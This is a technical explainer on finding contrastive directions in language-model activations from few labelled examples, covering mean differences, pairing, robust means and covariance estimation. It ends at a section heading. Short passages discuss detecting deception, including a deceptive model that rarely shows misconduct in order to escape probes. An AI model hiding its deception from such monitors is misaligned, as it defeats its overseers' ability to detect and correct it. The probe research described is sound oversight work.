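# Finding contrastive directions in neural activations from few labelled examples

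## What a contrastive direction is and why few examples make it hard to find

A contrastive direction is a vector in the space of a neural network's internal states, along which inputs that have some property differ from inputs that lack it. The property might be that a sentence is true, that a film review is favourable or that an answer is deceptive. Researchers estimate the vector from labelled examples, then use it to detect the property in new inputs, to change the network's output, or to remove the property from its internal states. The internal state of a medium-sized language model at one point in a text consists of about four thousand numbers, but there may be only fifty labelled examples with the property and fifty without it. Much of the difficulty in finding the direction comes from having so few examples for so many numbers. Some of it comes from how people choose the examples,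 and adding more examples chosen the same way does not fix that.

### Activations and a two-class data set

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for each position in the text, using the lists at earlier positions. An activation is the list at one layer and one position for one input. Its length, d, is the same at every layer. In Llama 2-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, two widely studied open models from Meta, d is 4,096.

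An activation is a point in a space with d coordinates, and a direction is a vector in that space. The projection of an activation onto a direction of length one is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It measures how far the point lies along the direction.

In a much-used example from *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with correct and incorrect countries. To find which activations to study, they ran a Llama 2 model on a true statement (Toronto is in Canada) and a false one (Chicago is in Canada). They copied single activations from the first run into the second and measured how much each changed the probability of the word TRUE relative to FALSE. One group of activations with a large effect was at the end of the statement, including the full stop. They therefore kept the activation at the full stop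 for every statement, which gave one cloud of points for true statements and another for false ones. The clouds were visibly separate when plotted on the two axes of greatest variation.

The models are old, but the data held up in a recent check. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of the statements alone and found them close to chance on most of the sets. In one transfer test, classifiers were trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations. The wording-only classifier scored 0.49, while the published classifiers trained on activations scored 0.97.

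### Differences in mean and differences in variance

The mean of a class is its average activation, taken coordinate by coordinate. We call the mean of the true statements μ₊, the mean of the false ones μ₋, and the difference between them δ = μ₊ − μ₋. A finite sample gives only an estimate of δ, called the mean difference.

The means give the centres of the clouds, and the covariance matrix Σ describes their shape. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from its mean. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when they tend to rise and fall together. Σ is a d × d table with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The spread of a cloud along a direction w of length one is the variance of its projections onto w, which equals wᵀΣw.

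An eigenvector of Σ is a vector v that Σ stretches without turning, so that Σv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Σ turns most vectors as well as stretching them. For example, let d = 2 and let Σ have the rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). Multiplying Σ by (1, 1) gives (8, 8), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8. Multiplying Σ by (1, −1) gives (2, −2), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. For a covariance matrix, λ is also the variance along v. The cloud in this example is an ellipse along the diagonal, with variance 8 along its length and 2 across it.

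Two classes can differ in their means or in their covariances. Suppose they form two round clouds of equal size in a plane, one to the left of the other. Subtracting one mean from the other gives the direction that separates them, while comparing their covariance matrices gives nothing, since the two are equal. Now suppose the clouds are long and narrow and cross at a shared centre, one running east–west and the other north–south. The true mean difference is zero, so any difference between the sample means is due to sampling noise. The east–west axis still distinguishes the classes, because one varies much more along it than the other. If the east–west and north–south variances are 9 and 1 for one class and 1 and 9 for the other, the difference of the two covariance matrices has 8 and −8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its eigenvectors lie along the two axes. Methods such as common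 spatial patterns, from research on brain signals, look for directions where the variances differ in this way.

Both kinds occur in language models. In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied filters that keep several directions at once. They split each filter into a part due to the separation of the means, a part due to the difference in covariance, and an average of the filters for the two classes. The covariance part is zero exactly when the two covariances are equal, and it can span several directions even when the means coincide. In tests of sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression on five models, the mean and covariance parts both helped to reconstruct contrasts from groups of text left out of the fitting. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra variation may still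 reflect topic or wording.

When two classes of equal size are pooled, the covariance of the mixture is the average within-class covariance plus ¼δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the class means. The axis of greatest variation therefore lies near δ only if the classes are far apart compared with the spread within them. Marks and Tegmark wrote city statements that varied little except in truth, so the true and false ones separate clearly in a plot.

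### The assumption behind a single direction

Subtracting two means always yields a vector, however the network handles the property. Treating that vector as the network's representation of the property is a modelling assumption, usually called the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses correspond to directions, and the weak form is that some do. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, judges the strong form almost certainly false for current language models and the weak form well supported. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give one worked-out account of how a truth direction could arise. They trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear beside other true ones. The model first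 memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false statements along a linear boundary, which improved its predictions of the text that followed.

The strong form has well-documented counterexamples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists days of the week and months, which lie on a circle, and numbers, which lie on a spiral. A circle needs two dimensions, because projecting it onto any one line puts points from opposite sides in the same spot. According to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), such features are still linear in a looser sense, since they occupy a low-dimensional flat subspace, but no single direction captures them.

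Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, feature and data set. Their best example is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear classifiers told black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% on the same network and board when the property was redefined as whether a stone belonged to the player to move or to the opponent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further by treating the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

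A direction has three uses, and each relies on the assumption to a different degree. To detect a property, one projects a new activation x onto the direction and compares the result with a threshold. To steer the model, one adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text. To remove the property, one subtracts from x its component along a unit vector u, leaving x − u(uᵀx). Detection works if the property can be read from the activations. Steering also requires that the later layers use the property, which Lee and colleagues treat as a separate claim with separate evidence. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model of features, that the best vectors for detection and steering can be nearly at right angles.

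### Why labelled examples are scarce

Statements about cities are easy to produce, but examples of the properties that matter most for oversight are harder to get, partly because the relevant behaviour is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider a future in which models produce plenty of acceptable behaviour and very little misconduct, either because training has suppressed it or because a deceptive model rarely shows it. They simulated this with as few as one to ten positive examples, alongside 1,750 negative ones in a spam task and 340 in a test of honesty. For their main results they held out no examples for tuning, reasoning that someone with only a handful of positives could not spare any.

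Human judgement also limits the supply of labelled examples. A false answer may be a lie or a mistake, and people often cannot tell which from the text alone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough on their own.

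The cleanest pairs of examples differ only in the property of interest, as when "Canada" replaces "Japan" in a sentence about Toronto. Many properties have no such pairs. For example, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, but the bridge has no opposite. Even when a property has an opposite, researchers must choose what to compare it with. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues point out that "This film is wonderful" can be compared with "This film is awful" or "This film lasts two hours". The first comparison contrasts praise with criticism, while the second contrasts an opinion with no opinion, so the two mean differences may not match.

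In practice, people often use few examples, both because labelled examples are scarce and because they hope a few will be enough. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition builds its vector from a single pair of prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used 100 pairs per concept in one of their collections. A reasonable case to use throughout is a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, with 50 labelled examples in each class.

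| Symbol or term | Meaning | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| d | coordinates in one activation | 4,096 |
| n | labelled examples per class | 50 |
| N | labelled examples in total | 100 |
| aspect ratio, γ | d divided by the number of examples behind an estimate | 82 for one class mean; 41 for an estimate from both classes |
| δ | true difference between the class means | 4,096 unknown numbers |
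| Σ | within-class covariance | 8,390,656 distinct entries |
| alignment | cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the one that unlimited data would give | 1 is perfect, 0 is a right angle |

### Sampling noise and confounding

Suppose for simplicity that, within each class, every coordinate varies independently with the same standard deviation σ. On each coordinate, the difference between two averages of 50 values then has a typical error of about σ√(2/50), or 0.2σ. This error is small, but the squared errors add up across all 4,096 coordinates, so the estimated vector is about 0.2σ × √4,096 = 12.8σ away from δ.

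Suppose the class centres lie 5σ apart. A threshold halfway between them along the true direction would classify more than 99% of new examples correctly. The estimated vector combines this 5σ of signal with 12.8σ of noise, nearly at right angles to it, so its alignment with the true direction is 0.36. Along the estimated direction, the training classes separate perfectly and appear almost 14σ apart, but accuracy on new examples is about 82%. More data of the same kind would reduce this sampling noise. With 5,000 examples per class, the alignment would be 0.97.

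Perfectly separating the training set is no evidence that a linear rule has found the contrastive direction when the rule has 4,096 adjustable weights and an offset but only 100 examples to fit. Barring coincidences in the data, some such rule will fit any labelling of those examples, even one made by tossing a coin.

With real activations, a direction can be easier to find than this calculation implies. Braun drew random subsets of contrast pairs from 36 data sets on model behaviour, using Llama 2-7B-Chat, and compared each subset's mean difference with one computed from 500 pairs. With 100 pairs, the cosine exceeded 0.9 on most data sets. The two members of a pair shared a question and differed in the appended answer, so much of the variation between questions cancels in the subtraction. The cosine somewhat overstates the accuracy, because the subsets were drawn from the same 500 pairs.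 If the pairs are independent, pure noise would give a cosine of about 0.45, and a measured 0.90 corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.87 with the true direction. The number of pairs needed for a stable vector also varied a good deal between data sets.

Confounding leads the estimate to the wrong vector. For the city statements, Marks and Tegmark report a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability that Llama 2-70B assigns to it. A direction for likely text would therefore look like a truth direction on those data, and adding more cities would not separate the two. For negated statements the correlation is −0.63, because the model still rates France the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Directions trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind, which is fair evidence that the model encodes something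 about truth beyond plausibility. However, Marks and Tegmark could not distinguish truth from what is commonly believed.

Negation also reveals a confound that depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained linear classifiers on simple factual statements and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a random true statement ranks above a random false one. From the fourth layer on, the classifiers were nearly perfect on statements of the same kind, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. Random scores would have given 0.5, so an AUROC near 0 means that the classifiers had learned a stable feature whose relation to truth flips when "not" is added to the sentence.

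Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately introduced a confound. For each of ten concepts, they built two training sets, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The sets were the same size, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the difference in results. The mean-based direction from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction and a steering score of 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the natural mix. Subtracting the known topic component raised the score to 0.583. In ordinary work the topic direction is not known in advance, and style, formatting and length can cause the same problem.

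In the extreme case, the training examples cannot separate the candidate directions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines models that always give the answer their instructions prescribe. On every training example, truth and the prescribed answer can then be inferred from each other, so no fitting procedure can determine which of the two a direction represents, even though truth can still be read linearly from the activations.

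A different kind of data helps. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) builds test sets in which truth conflicts with likelihood or with following instructions, so a detector that tracks the wrong property visibly fails. More varied training data can also help. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a classifier trained on one form of lying scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on a collection covering five types of truth, while a classifier trained on all the domains did well on every set.

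## The difference between class means

The most direct estimate of δ comes from averaging each class and subtracting. Run the model on every labelled text and record the activation at one chosen layer and position. Average the n activations from texts with the property, coordinate by coordinate, and call the result x̄₊. Average the n activations from texts without the property to get x̄₋. The mean difference is

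δ̂ = x̄₊ − x̄₋.

For detection, a natural threshold is halfway between the two projected class averages. The estimate itself needs no tuning and no covariance matrix.

The subtraction is needed because activations are not centred at zero. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) describes each activation as a component common to all inputs plus a component specific to the input. The common component dominates the cosine between any two raw activations. Both class averages contain this component, so it cancels in δ̂.

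Contrastive Activation Addition (Rimsky et al., 2024) made this estimator standard for steering. Its examples were multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer et al., 2026) traces the arithmetic to 2019 work on word vectors. The estimator is still a common default, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* uses it to build its vectors.

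### The expected squared error

Take a single coordinate j, with variance Σⱼⱼ inside each class. The average of n independent values has variance Σⱼⱼ/n. The two class averages come from different examples, so their errors are independent and the variances add up to 2Σⱼⱼ/n. Summing over all coordinates gives the expected squared distance between the estimate and the truth:

E‖δ̂ − δ‖² = 2 tr(Σ)/n,

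where tr(Σ), the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ. Correlations between coordinates do not affect this total. If the classes differ in size and covariance, the error is tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove one half of this result for directions that separate examples of a concept, such as striped images, from random inputs. For fixed concept examples and N random inputs, the total variance of the mean difference is tr(Σ)/N. Their experiments on images, tables, text and combined image–text models confirm the 1/N decline, which the mean difference follows more closely than the other estimators they tried.

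The error also inflates the length of the estimate. Since it averages to zero, the expected squared length of δ̂ is ‖δ‖² + 2 tr(Σ)/n. In thousands of dimensions the error is usually almost at right angles to δ, so the alignment is approximately

‖δ‖ / √(‖δ‖² + 2 tr(Σ)/n).

In the running case, suppose each of the 4,096 coordinates has variance 1 and the class centres lie 8 apart. With 50 examples per class, the expected squared error is 2 × 4,096/50, or about 164, so the error is about 12.8 long. The alignment is then 8/√(64 + 164) = 0.53, an angle of 58 degrees. With 500 examples per class, the alignment rises to 0.89. Reaching 0.95 takes about 1,200 examples per class, and 0.99 takes about 6,300.

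Adding examples to only one class soon stops helping. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used image collection, has about 50 examples, while random images are practically unlimited. In the running case, 50 positive examples and infinitely many negative ones would give an alignment of 0.66, because the error in the positive average remains.

The inflated length may explain a result in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), which steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and varied the number of examples used to compute each vector. As the number grew, the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank, yet steering improved and the model tolerated larger multipliers. The formula predicts this shrinkage. In the running case, the length of δ̂ falls from about 15.1 at 50 examples per class to 9.0 at 500 because it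 contains less noise.

Their data also show why it matters whether examples are independent. Each behaviour had 200 examples, built from five positive and five negative prompts, each combined with 20 questions. Each class mean therefore averages the quirks of individual prompts over only five prompts, however many questions follow each one. If activations that share a prompt had a correlation of 0.2, the 100 examples in a class would be equivalent to only about 21 independent ones.

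### What matched pairs gain

Suppose each positive example has a matched negative partner. If ρ is the correlation between partners on each coordinate, the variance of their difference is Σⱼⱼ + Σⱼⱼ − 2ρΣⱼⱼ, or 2(1 − ρ)Σⱼⱼ. Averaging n such differences and summing over coordinates gives

E‖δ̂ − δ‖² = 2(1 − ρ) tr(Σ)/n.

With ρ = 0.8, the error is a fifth of what it would be for unrelated examples, so 50 pairs are as good as 250 independent examples per class. The alignment in the running case rises from 0.53 to 0.81. A negative ρ would increase the error.

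The gain from pairing comes from how people collect the data. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so, as Braun notes, shuffling the partners after collection leaves the vector unchanged. But shuffling hides how precise the vector is, because the smaller error shows up only in the spread of the original pair differences.

| Examples per class | Correlation within pairs | Expected squared error | Typical length of δ̂ | Alignment | Accuracy on new examples |
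|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 164 | 15.1 | 0.53 | 98.3% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 33 | 9.8 | 0.81 | 99.9% |
| 500 | 0 | 16 | 9.0 | 0.89 | above 99.9% |

### Why high accuracy does not imply good alignment

In the first row of the table, the estimated direction is poor but still makes an excellent classifier. New activations have a standard deviation of 1 along any direction. Along the estimated direction, the class centres are 8 × 0.53 = 4.24 apart, so each lies 2.12 standard deviations from the threshold. If the activations are normally distributed, 98.3% of new examples fall on the correct side, and a test on 50 new examples would give a perfect score about 40% of the time.

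The difference between the estimated and true directions matters for other uses. Moving an activation by 8 along the true direction requires adding the whole estimated vector, which also moves it by 12.8 in directions unrelated to the property. Removing the property works even less well, because subtracting the component along the estimated direction only reduces the distance between the class centres from 8 to 6.8, and a new classifier could still separate the classes almost perfectly.

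*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) measured the same gap in real models. Language models wrote stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, first writing a shared setup for each pair of stories. With eight stories per side, the mean difference separated held-out stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. But mean differences computed from two separate sets of eight stories per side had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the AUROC rose to between 0.985 and 0.997, and the cosine similarity to between 0.91 and 0.93.

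These figures fit the error formula well. When two independent estimates are equally aligned with the true direction, the cosine between them is roughly the square of that alignment, so the cosines of 0.39 and 0.47 at eight stories imply alignments of about 0.62 and 0.69. If the squared error falls as 1/n, those cosines should rise to 0.91 and 0.93 at 128 stories, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues found. At 500 stories the formula gives about 0.98, and they measured 0.994 to 0.995. Their two halves of 500 stories came from one collection with the same languages and genres, so the halves may not have been fully independent.

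### The least-squares argument

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, offer a theoretical reason for preferring the mean difference. Let h₋ be a negative activation and h₊ its positive partner. Steering adds the same vector v to every activation, so they look for the v that brings negative activations closest to their partners on average:

L(v) = E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖².

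The gradient of L with respect to v is 2v − 2E(h₊ − h₋). It is zero only when v = E(h₊ − h₋), which is δ. L is convex, so this point is the minimum. The result holds for two clouds of any shape, as long as their averages are finite.

Splitting the square shows how much the best shift achieves. Write D for h₊ − h₋. Then

L(v) = E‖D − δ‖² + ‖δ − v‖²,

because the cross term averages to zero. No choice of v affects the first term, which equals 2(1 − ρ) tr(Σ), or 1,638 in the running case with ρ = 0.8. With no steering at all, L is 1,702. The optimal shift therefore removes less than 4% of the average squared distance between partners.

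The theorem holds even if the labels are assigned by tossing a coin, so it is not evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. It concerns distances between activations and does not cover how later layers respond to them. Im and Li acknowledge that a constant shift may work for the average example and still fail for many individual ones.

The objective also ignores activations that are already positive, although in practice people steer those too. Im and Li tested the effect of steering them on seven behaviours with a Llama chat model. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the right answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's average probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points.

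Over all the multiple-choice questions, the mean difference was still the best of the four vectors compared. On refusal, for example, it reached 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier's direction and 64% for the direction along which the pair differences varied most. When GPT-4 scored free text, the mean difference did best on four behaviours and the classifier's direction on three. These experiments support steering with the mean difference better than the theorem does, because the theorem would hold even if steering had no effect on the output.

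### How quickly the estimate settles

In Braun's convergence study, the mean difference from 100 pairs was close to the one from 500 on most of the 36 data sets. The data sets contain two-choice questions about a model's conduct and personality, and Braun recorded the layer 13 activations at the answer. Braun drew 25 random subsets at each size from 15 to 150 pairs, in steps of 15. At 150 pairs, the average cosine similarity with the 500-pair reference exceeded 0.95 on most data sets, though the overlap between the subsets and the reference inflates this value. Braun judged about 150 pairs sufficient for most of the behaviours and used 250 in later experiments.

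The behaviours that were easier to steer generally converged faster. One ratio, r, explains most of the difference in speed. It is the typical length of a single pair difference divided by the length of the true mean difference. The alignment after n pairs is about 1/√(1 + (r² − 1)/n). When r is 3, 15 pairs give an alignment of 0.81 and 150 give 0.97. When r is 6, the same numbers of pairs give 0.55 and 0.90.

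Braun plotted a version of this ratio for all 36 data sets and found lower values for the behaviours that can be steered well. A low ratio means that the individual pair differences point in similar directions, so their mean necessarily converges faster. The link with steering is empirical, and it suggests that a behaviour whose vector converges slowly may be hard to steer even with a precisely estimated vector.

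### Coordinates with high variance

The trace adds up variances, so a few coordinates can dominate the error. Suppose one of the 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and carries no information about the class. With 50 examples per class, the typical error on that coordinate is 20, and the alignment drops from 0.53 to 0.32. Accuracy falls much more, because the estimated vector gives this coordinate a weight of about 20 and new activations typically vary by 100 along it. The resulting noise is much larger than the difference between the classes, so the classifier is barely better than chance. Without that coordinate, it would reach 98% accuracy.

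*Selective Steering* (2026) calls the mean difference the most established way to construct a steering vector and describes it as the direction that "maximally separates the two classes". This direction does maximize the distance between the projected class averages. However, accuracy depends on that distance relative to the spread within each class, which the mean difference generally doesn't maximize. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for the spread by using the covariance matrix.

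Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation is simpler and would fix this example. It requires estimating only 4,096 variances, each from 100 examples, but it cannot help when the large variance lies along a combination of coordinates. Rescaling also changes the vector's units, so anyone who wants to add it to a model must first convert it back to the original ones. Wenkmann and Garreau compared raw and rescaled activations in a small model trained on tabular data. Rescaling changed the size of the variance, but the variance still generally declined with more examples.

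### Outliers and robust means

Every example has a weight of 1/n in its class average, however unusual it is. In the running case, a typical activation lies 64 from its class centre. In a class of 50 examples, a single activation ten times as far away shifts the average by 12.8. That shift is as large as the ordinary sampling noise in δ̂, and it lowers the alignment to about 0.40.

Robust estimators limit this influence. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) lists several, including the geometric median, and explains that most methods give suspected outliers less weight, sometimes none. For a single coordinate, the trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, achieves the best possible rate of error, according to *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026). In thousands of dimensions, outliers are harder to recognise. A mislabelled example in the running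 case lies about 64.5 from the centre of the class it was wrongly put in. Correctly labelled examples lie about 64 away, give or take 0.7, so distance from the centre hardly distinguishes them.

Anderson and colleagues tested how much corruption the mean difference tolerates. They used six behaviours, three open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and 800 training pairs per behaviour, and corrupted up to 40% of the pairs. Steering usually kept working until 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupted. Replacing pairs with activations from random strings of characters shortened the vector but barely changed its direction. Swapping the labels within pairs also changed the vector's length more than its direction.

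Reversing the labels of a fraction ε of the pairs shrinks the expected mean difference from δ to (1 − 2ε)δ without changing its direction. With 800 pairs, a larger multiplier can largely compensate. It helps less with 50 examples per class, where the noise is larger and the reversals shrink only the signal. In the running case, reversing 20% of the labels would reduce the alignment from 0.53 to 0.35, and no multiplier can restore it. The tolerance of 10 to 20% may therefore not hold for small data sets.

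Pairs from a different behaviour caused the most problems because they consistently shift the average towards another direction. The steered model could then also show that second behaviour, while steering towards the first behaviour looked nearly normal.

An estimator by Lee and Valiant worked best in these tests. It uses the ordinary mean to find the central part of the data, gives points outside it less weight the farther away they are, and averages again. It matched the result from clean data when up to 30% of the data was random text, and came close when labels were swapped, except when 40% were swapped. Median-of-means, which combines the averages of several groups, and two other methods mostly gave nearly the same results as the plain mean. Computing a robust mean of the pair differences generally removed outliers less well than computing one for each class.

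Anderson and colleagues point out that theoretical guarantees for roughly normal data require on the order of d/ε² examples. With 4,096 coordinates and 10% outliers, that is about 400,000, before any constant factor. In practice, the Lee–Valiant estimator still corrected only part of the damage with about 8,000 examples. It can also reduce the weight of the wrong examples. When Anderson and colleagues mixed power-seeking examples into data on wealth-seeking, two behaviours whose directions have a cosine of 0.77, the estimator gave less weight to wealth-seeking examples and produced a vector closer to power-seeking than the plain mean was.

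## What goes wrong when a covariance matrix is estimated from few examples

Linear discriminant analysis multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ, so that directions with a large spread count for less. The covariance has to be estimated from the same labelled examples as the class means, and it contains far more unknown numbers.

### Directions with zero estimated variance

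To estimate Σ, subtract from each activation the average of its own class, which leaves a residual r. Then multiply the coordinates of each residual in pairs and average over all N examples:

S = (1/N)(r₁r₁ᵀ + r₂r₂ᵀ + …), with one term per example.

When d is 4,096, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The 100 examples in the running case contain 409,600 numbers, or about one for every 20 entries to be estimated.

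When there are far fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in most of the space. The residuals of N examples around their average add up to zero, so they span at most N − 1 of the d dimensions. That leaves at least d − N + 1 dimensions at right angles to every residual, where the estimated variance is exactly zero, whatever the true variance is. With 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, this happens in at least 3,997 dimensions. Subtracting a separate average for each of two classes raises that minimum to 3,998.

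The inverse of a covariance matrix multiplies each eigenvector by 1/λ, where λ is its eigenvalue. Some of S's eigenvalues are zero, so S has no inverse. Along the part of the mean difference that is orthogonal to the residuals, all 50 positive training examples have the same projection, and all 50 negative ones share a different projection. The distance between the classes divided by the spread within them is therefore infinite, and it would usually be infinite for randomly assigned labels too.

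The pseudo-inverse avoids dividing by zero by inverting only the non-zero eigenvalues and ignoring the other directions. This discards most of the signal. For example, if Σ is the identity matrix, the residuals span a random 98-dimensional subspace, which on average contains 98/4,096, or 2.4%, of the squared length of the mean difference.

### The Marchenko–Pastur law

With more examples than coordinates, S normally has an inverse, but that inverse can still be inaccurate. The variance along a direction chosen in advance is easy to estimate. For normally distributed data, its typical relative error is √(2/N), or 14% with 100 examples. But the eigenvectors of S are computed from the sample itself. The first is the direction in which the sample varies most, so its eigenvalue is too large. The last eigenvalue is too small for the same reason.

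Marchenko and Pastur worked out the size of this effect in 1967. Let the true covariance be the identity, so that every true eigenvalue is 1, and let d and N grow together with d/N = γ. For γ up to 1, the estimated eigenvalues then follow the density

f(λ) = √((γ₊ − λ)(λ − γ₋)) / (2πγλ), between γ₋ = (1 − √γ)² and γ₊ = (1 + √γ)².

*Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) illustrates the law with 1,000 simulated examples of 500 coordinates, so γ is 0.5. The true distribution is the same in every direction, but the estimated eigenvalues run from about 0.09 to 2.91. Someone who saw only these values might conclude that the data had a few important directions.

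When γ is above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are zero and the same formula describes the rest. At γ = 4, three quarters are zero and the others lie between 1 and 9. The average over all the eigenvalues, including the zeros, is still 1, so the non-zero ones are too large.

The last column of the table below shows how this affects a direction when the mean difference is known exactly. The true covariance is the identity, so multiplying the mean difference by its inverse should change nothing, but S⁻¹ stretches some directions more than others. At γ = 0.5, the largest stretching factor is 34 times the smallest. The resulting direction's alignment with the true one drops to √(1 − γ).

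| Examples, with d = 4,096 | γ | Zero eigenvalues | Range of the others (true value 1) | Alignment after inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 409,600 | 0.01 | none | 0.81 to 1.21 | 0.995 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | none | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.95 |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | none | 0.09 to 2.91 | 0.71 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 75% | 1 to 9 | no inverse |
| 100 | 41 | 97.6% | 29 to 55 | no inverse |

The inverse is least accurate when there are barely enough examples for it to exist. With 4,500 examples, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.002, so S⁻¹ multiplies the component along its eigenvector by more than 400 when the correct factor is 1, and the alignment is 0.30.

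The true covariance need not be the identity. Lolas (2020), in *Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory*, states the general version of the law. Let H be the distribution of the true eigenvalues, and let m(z) be the average of 1/(λ − z) over the estimated ones. In the limit,

m(z) = ∫ dH(t) / [t(1 − γ − γz·m(z)) − z].

If every true eigenvalue is 1, this equation is quadratic, and its solution gives the density above. For other spectra, a computer can solve it numerically. In the limit, the largest estimated eigenvalue is at most (1 + √γ)² times the largest true one, a factor of 55 in the running example. Lolas counts noise in the covariance estimate among the main problems of discriminant analysis in high dimensions. Chalvidal, Coeurdoux and Vanden-Eijnden (2026), in *Covariance Shrinkage via Stochastic Interpolation*, also describe large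 eigenvalues being overestimated and small ones underestimated, and add that sampling noise distorts the eigenvectors too.

### When a high-variance direction is detectable

The error in an estimated eigenvector can be calculated exactly in the spiked model, where one direction u has variance s > 1 and every direction perpendicular to u has variance 1. If s is large enough, one estimated eigenvalue lies above the Marchenko–Pastur range, and its eigenvector points partly along u.

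Bandeira and colleagues derive the threshold as follows. An estimated eigenvalue λ above the range has to satisfy

average of t/(λ − t) = 1/(s − 1),

where t runs over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. The left-hand side is greatest when λ is at the upper edge γ₊, where it equals 1/√γ, and it falls as λ moves away. A solution outside the range therefore exists only if 1/(s − 1) is smaller than 1/√γ, which means

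s > 1 + √γ.

Above the threshold, according to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), the largest estimated eigenvalue tends to s(1 + γ/(s − 1)), and the squared alignment of its eigenvector with u tends to

(1 − γ/(s − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(s − 1)).

At γ = 4 the threshold is 3. A spike of 10 produces an estimated eigenvalue of 14.4, well above the upper edge at 9, and the estimated direction has a cosine of 0.81 with the true one. With the 100 examples of the running case, the threshold rises to 7.4. The same spike then gives an eigenvalue of 55.5, just above the edge at 54.8, and a cosine of 0.30. A spike of 100 would give a cosine of 0.84.

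If s is below the threshold, the angle between the top estimated eigenvector and u approaches 90 degrees (*Sparse PCA*, 2024). This eigenvector still has the largest eigenvalue in the sample, and the calculation includes no warning that it is noise.

Labels make it possible to partly recover δ even below the threshold. When two equal classes are pooled without labels, the distance between their centres adds a spike to the covariance along δ. If the centres are 8 apart, s = 1 + 8²/4 = 17, and the top eigenvector of 100 unlabelled activations has an alignment of 0.49 with δ, almost as good as the 0.53 of the labelled mean difference. If the centres are 5 apart, s = 7.25, which is just below the threshold, so the top eigenvector's theoretical alignment is zero, while the labelled mean difference still reaches 0.36.

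In a real sample, the first of those figures would be small but not exactly zero. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) notes that when d and N are fixed, the chance of losing the true direction grows gradually, with no sharp threshold. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) studies a regime closer to the running case, in which d grows while the number of examples stays fixed. In that regime, an estimated eigenvector that doesn't match the true one is often at a right angle to it. In one case, only the first eigenvector is recovered, and all the others are at right angles to the true ones.

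### How real activations depart from the model

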